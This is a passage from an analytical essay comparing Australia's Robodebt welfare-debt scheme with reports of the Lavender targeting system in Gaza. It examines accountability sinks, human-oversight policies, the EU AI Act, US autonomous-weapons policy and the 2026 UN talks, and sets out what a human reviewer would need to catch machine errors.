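In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not comply with the legislation, for which the department was responsible. In early 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned senior managers that the scheme was raising false debts. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. A law firm reached a similar conclusion in 2018, but its advice remained a draft. Whiteford had also criticised averaging in 2017, though ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* quotes him as thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have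 done that".

Australia's Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but the government kept it going until November 2019. By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, as Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports. The government refunded what it had collected and settled a class action. In 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

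The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes referred several people to other bodies. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could impose penalties such as fines and demotions only on those still working in the public service.

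The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence (IDM, *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*). It later reversed that decision, after the inspector who oversees it criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 it concluded that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by an independent member of parliament, reports that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman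 in 2017.

The commission did not refer either of them for criminal prosecution, and it cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. Holmes had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to make an obvious inquiry. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading.

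The rule was repeatable, and anyone with the man's earnings records and a calculator could have predicted his false debt to the dollar, so an opaque algorithm was not the cause. The department could also have worked out beforehand which groups the rule would harm. A calculable rule of the kind Weber valued offers little protection if officials apply it without legal authority. But recipients could not see how the institution was acting. They did not know about the 2014 advice, and two officials misled people whose job was to check the scheme.

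### Accountability sinks

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies describes a passenger who complains to an airline's gate employee about a cancelled flight. The employee did not write the airline's policy and cannot change it, and the managers who can change it never meet the passenger. Davies calls this an *accountability sink*. People affected by a decision cannot reach anyone who could change it, so their complaints have no effect on later decisions.

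Robodebt recipients could telephone staff, who had no power over the averaging rule, or appeal to the tribunal, which could cancel a particular debt. The department did not appeal against Carney's rulings, and the tribunal published decisions only from its higher level, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed and the rule still applied to everyone else.

In an accountability sink, blame may reach nobody, whereas in a moral crumple zone it falls on the nearest operator. A sink also differs from agency laundering because it can form without a responsible person hiding behind it. Davies's idea explains well why hundreds of thousands of complaints changed so little, but it explains less about Withnell and Wilson, who misled people who asked about the scheme and could have acted on an honest answer.

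### Whether a human reviewer would have helped

Many governments have tried to prevent such failures by requiring a person to oversee the software. Ben Green reviewed 41 of these policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that an official have the final say, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

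Green finds, first, that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. They defer to wrong advice, or they override the software when it is right. Second, the policies make it easier to justify using faulty software, since an agency can point to the reviewer when someone objects. Green would require an agency to show beforehand that the software suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to seek public approval. Much of the evidence for the first finding comes from experiments and from judges who use risk scores. It does not rule out that reviewers could do better in a well-designed office, but it is a good reason to require the agency to prove that its reviewers do.

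The European Union's AI Act of 2024 partly addresses the first finding. It classes AI that public bodies use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits as high-risk. Developers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, override it and remain aware of automation bias, and public bodies must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, awareness of automation bias does not remove it, and the Act has no general requirement that public bodies test whether their overseers catch errors. In relation to the second finding, the Act requires public bodies to assess a system's effects on people's rights before they first use it. They must report the result to a regulator but do not need the public's approval. These duties will not apply to welfare systems until December 2027.

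EU data protection law deals more directly with human review that is only a formality. It generally protects people from significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so the rule can apply to the agency even when a bank employee takes the final step.

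The AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### What is known about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call into a system called Lavender. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who had served during the war in Gaza and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets, told him that Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how closely they resembled known militants. They said that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

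According to the officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 10 percent were wrong. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining why each name was on them. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The sources also said that commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

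The army denied the central claim, telling The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal requirements.

Both sides agree that the army uses software to assemble information about suspected militants and that people have some part in approving targets. They disagree about whether the software predicts who is a militant and whether the human check is real. Abraham also cites a 2023 public lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI unit described a tool that finds people who resemble known militants. The lecture makes the army's denial harder to accept, but it does not confirm the reported error rate, the reported 20-second checks or how the army used Lavender after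 October 2023.

If the officers' figures are right, the system had aggregate predictability but almost no case predictability. A 10 percent error rate across 37,000 people would mean that about 3,700 were wrongly marked. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and a sample of 300 names would leave a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points either way, even if the checkers made no mistakes. The short review could catch very few of these errors. The sources said that Lavender sometimes mistook police officers, civil defence workers, and militants' relatives or people who shared their names for militants. Most of the people misidentified this way would be men, so checking that the target was male would not reveal the mistake.

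### How practice lowers the standard

Sparrow expected that faster battles would push armies to give up human approval. According to the officers, the army kept human approval but reduced it to a formality. The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss explain how this can happen without anyone announcing a change of policy.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), Bode and Huelss argue that standards of acceptable conduct come from what armed forces routinely do as well as from treaties. Their main evidence is air defence, where navies and armies have for decades used systems that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically, because people react too slowly. An operator supervises but may have only seconds to intervene. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Bode and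 Huelss argue that as states kept using such systems, they came to treat this minimal supervision as appropriate without ever openly agreeing that it was. As a result, existing practice already favours a low standard when diplomats later discuss how much human control is enough.

One objection is that a state could accept 20 seconds of review before intercepting an incoming missile but not before attacking a man at home with his family. Practice can also provoke people into demanding a higher standard. Bode and Huelss show how a standard can fall quietly, but not that it must. Their argument is most convincing where the official wording is vague enough to stay the same while practice changes.

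### US policy and the UN talks in late 2026

Since 2012, the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that neither the original directive nor the 2023 version specifies what level is appropriate or who decides.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the department in June 2026 to rewrite the directive. The rewrite was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop. This is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further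 intervention by an operator. The official also said that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, but assigning responsibility does not give the operator any more control.

According to Liang, a bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee that June would add requirements for weapons to have a way for operators to intervene, and records of the data and logic used to select targets. The department would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate's text would become law.

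Meanwhile, the department is trying to field autonomous weapons faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a 30 November memo sets October 2027 as the date for a new command to begin operating. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command himself, though some of its planned budget powers may need legislation.

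There is still no international treaty on autonomous weapons. Talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. At the convention's Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, states instead agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument" that may or may not be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

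Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft changed on the last night of the talks. At about two in the morning, it called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had disappeared. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. But diplomats quoted by The Guardian and relayed in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* said that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans looked for a compromise, although Washington was also reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

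The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. According to A News, the Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and systems that directly target people. Robodebt is a reason to want more than a ban on unpredictable weapons, because a machine can apply a bad rule predictably.

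### What a reviewer would need

In Robodebt, the department removed the routine human check, whereas in Gaza, according to Abraham's sources, the army kept one that achieved very little. The army can still say that a person approved every target.

A reviewer first needs enough time. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If each name took half an hour, the list would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for 100 officers. Half an hour may still be too short, and some targets move, but whether reviews could be longer probably depended on staffing and priorities as well as technology.

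Time to review a decision is of little use without information from outside the system. A welfare officer would have needed payslips to discover that the averaged income was false. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. An officer who saw only the label could not have known that it was out of date.

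The reviewer's authority has to extend beyond the individual case. Carney could cancel a debt but could not stop the department from averaging someone else's income the next day. The outcome when the reviewer does nothing also matters. If no payment in the invented welfare office could stop without the clerk's approval, delay would at least not harm the claimant. Even then, a reviewer who faithfully applies the criteria cannot correct wrong ones, such as the number of civilian deaths that commanders will accept.

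Finally, she needs protection if she objects. Taylor's warning changed nothing. The government did not renew Carney's tribunal appointment later in 2017, and although nobody has shown that his rulings were the reason, other members might have concluded that they were. A soldier who slows down a bombing campaign probably has more to fear than a tribunal member does.

An institution can check whether its reviewers are making a difference by comparing how often they reject the machine's output with how often that output is wrong. If 10 percent of the names on a list are wrong and reviewers reject 1 percent of all the names, they are missing at least nine out of ten errors. A high rejection rate would be less informative, since reviewers might be rejecting correct names.

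### What an inquiry can establish

This comparison requires records that the institution holds. The government gave the Robodebt Royal Commission over 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence in 303 hours of hearings, according to the Commission's figures, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The anti-corruption inquiry also used compulsory notices and heard more than 40 witnesses, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Monthly update March 2026* (2026). With these powers, investigators could compare what officials said with what they had written at the time, and establish who knew about the legal problem and when. Moral responsibility depends on what officials knew, which outsiders can seldom prove.

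Abraham could compare his sources' accounts, but he could not compel the army to hand over the sample behind the 10 percent figure or the logs of how long officers spent on each name. The army's lawyers could not question his sources. Six consistent accounts from insiders are serious evidence that the practices existed, but weaker evidence of how common they were or who authorised them.

Inquiries with legal powers can still reach different conclusions and hear evidence in private. Holmes and the anti-corruption commission judged Morrison differently, and Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the commission for hearing its witnesses in private. Inquiries also depend on a government willing to hold them. The Royal Commission began in August 2022, almost three years after Robodebt ended, because a new government had promised it while campaigning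 for election. Abraham, by contrast, published six months into the war, while the army could still have changed how it chose its targets.
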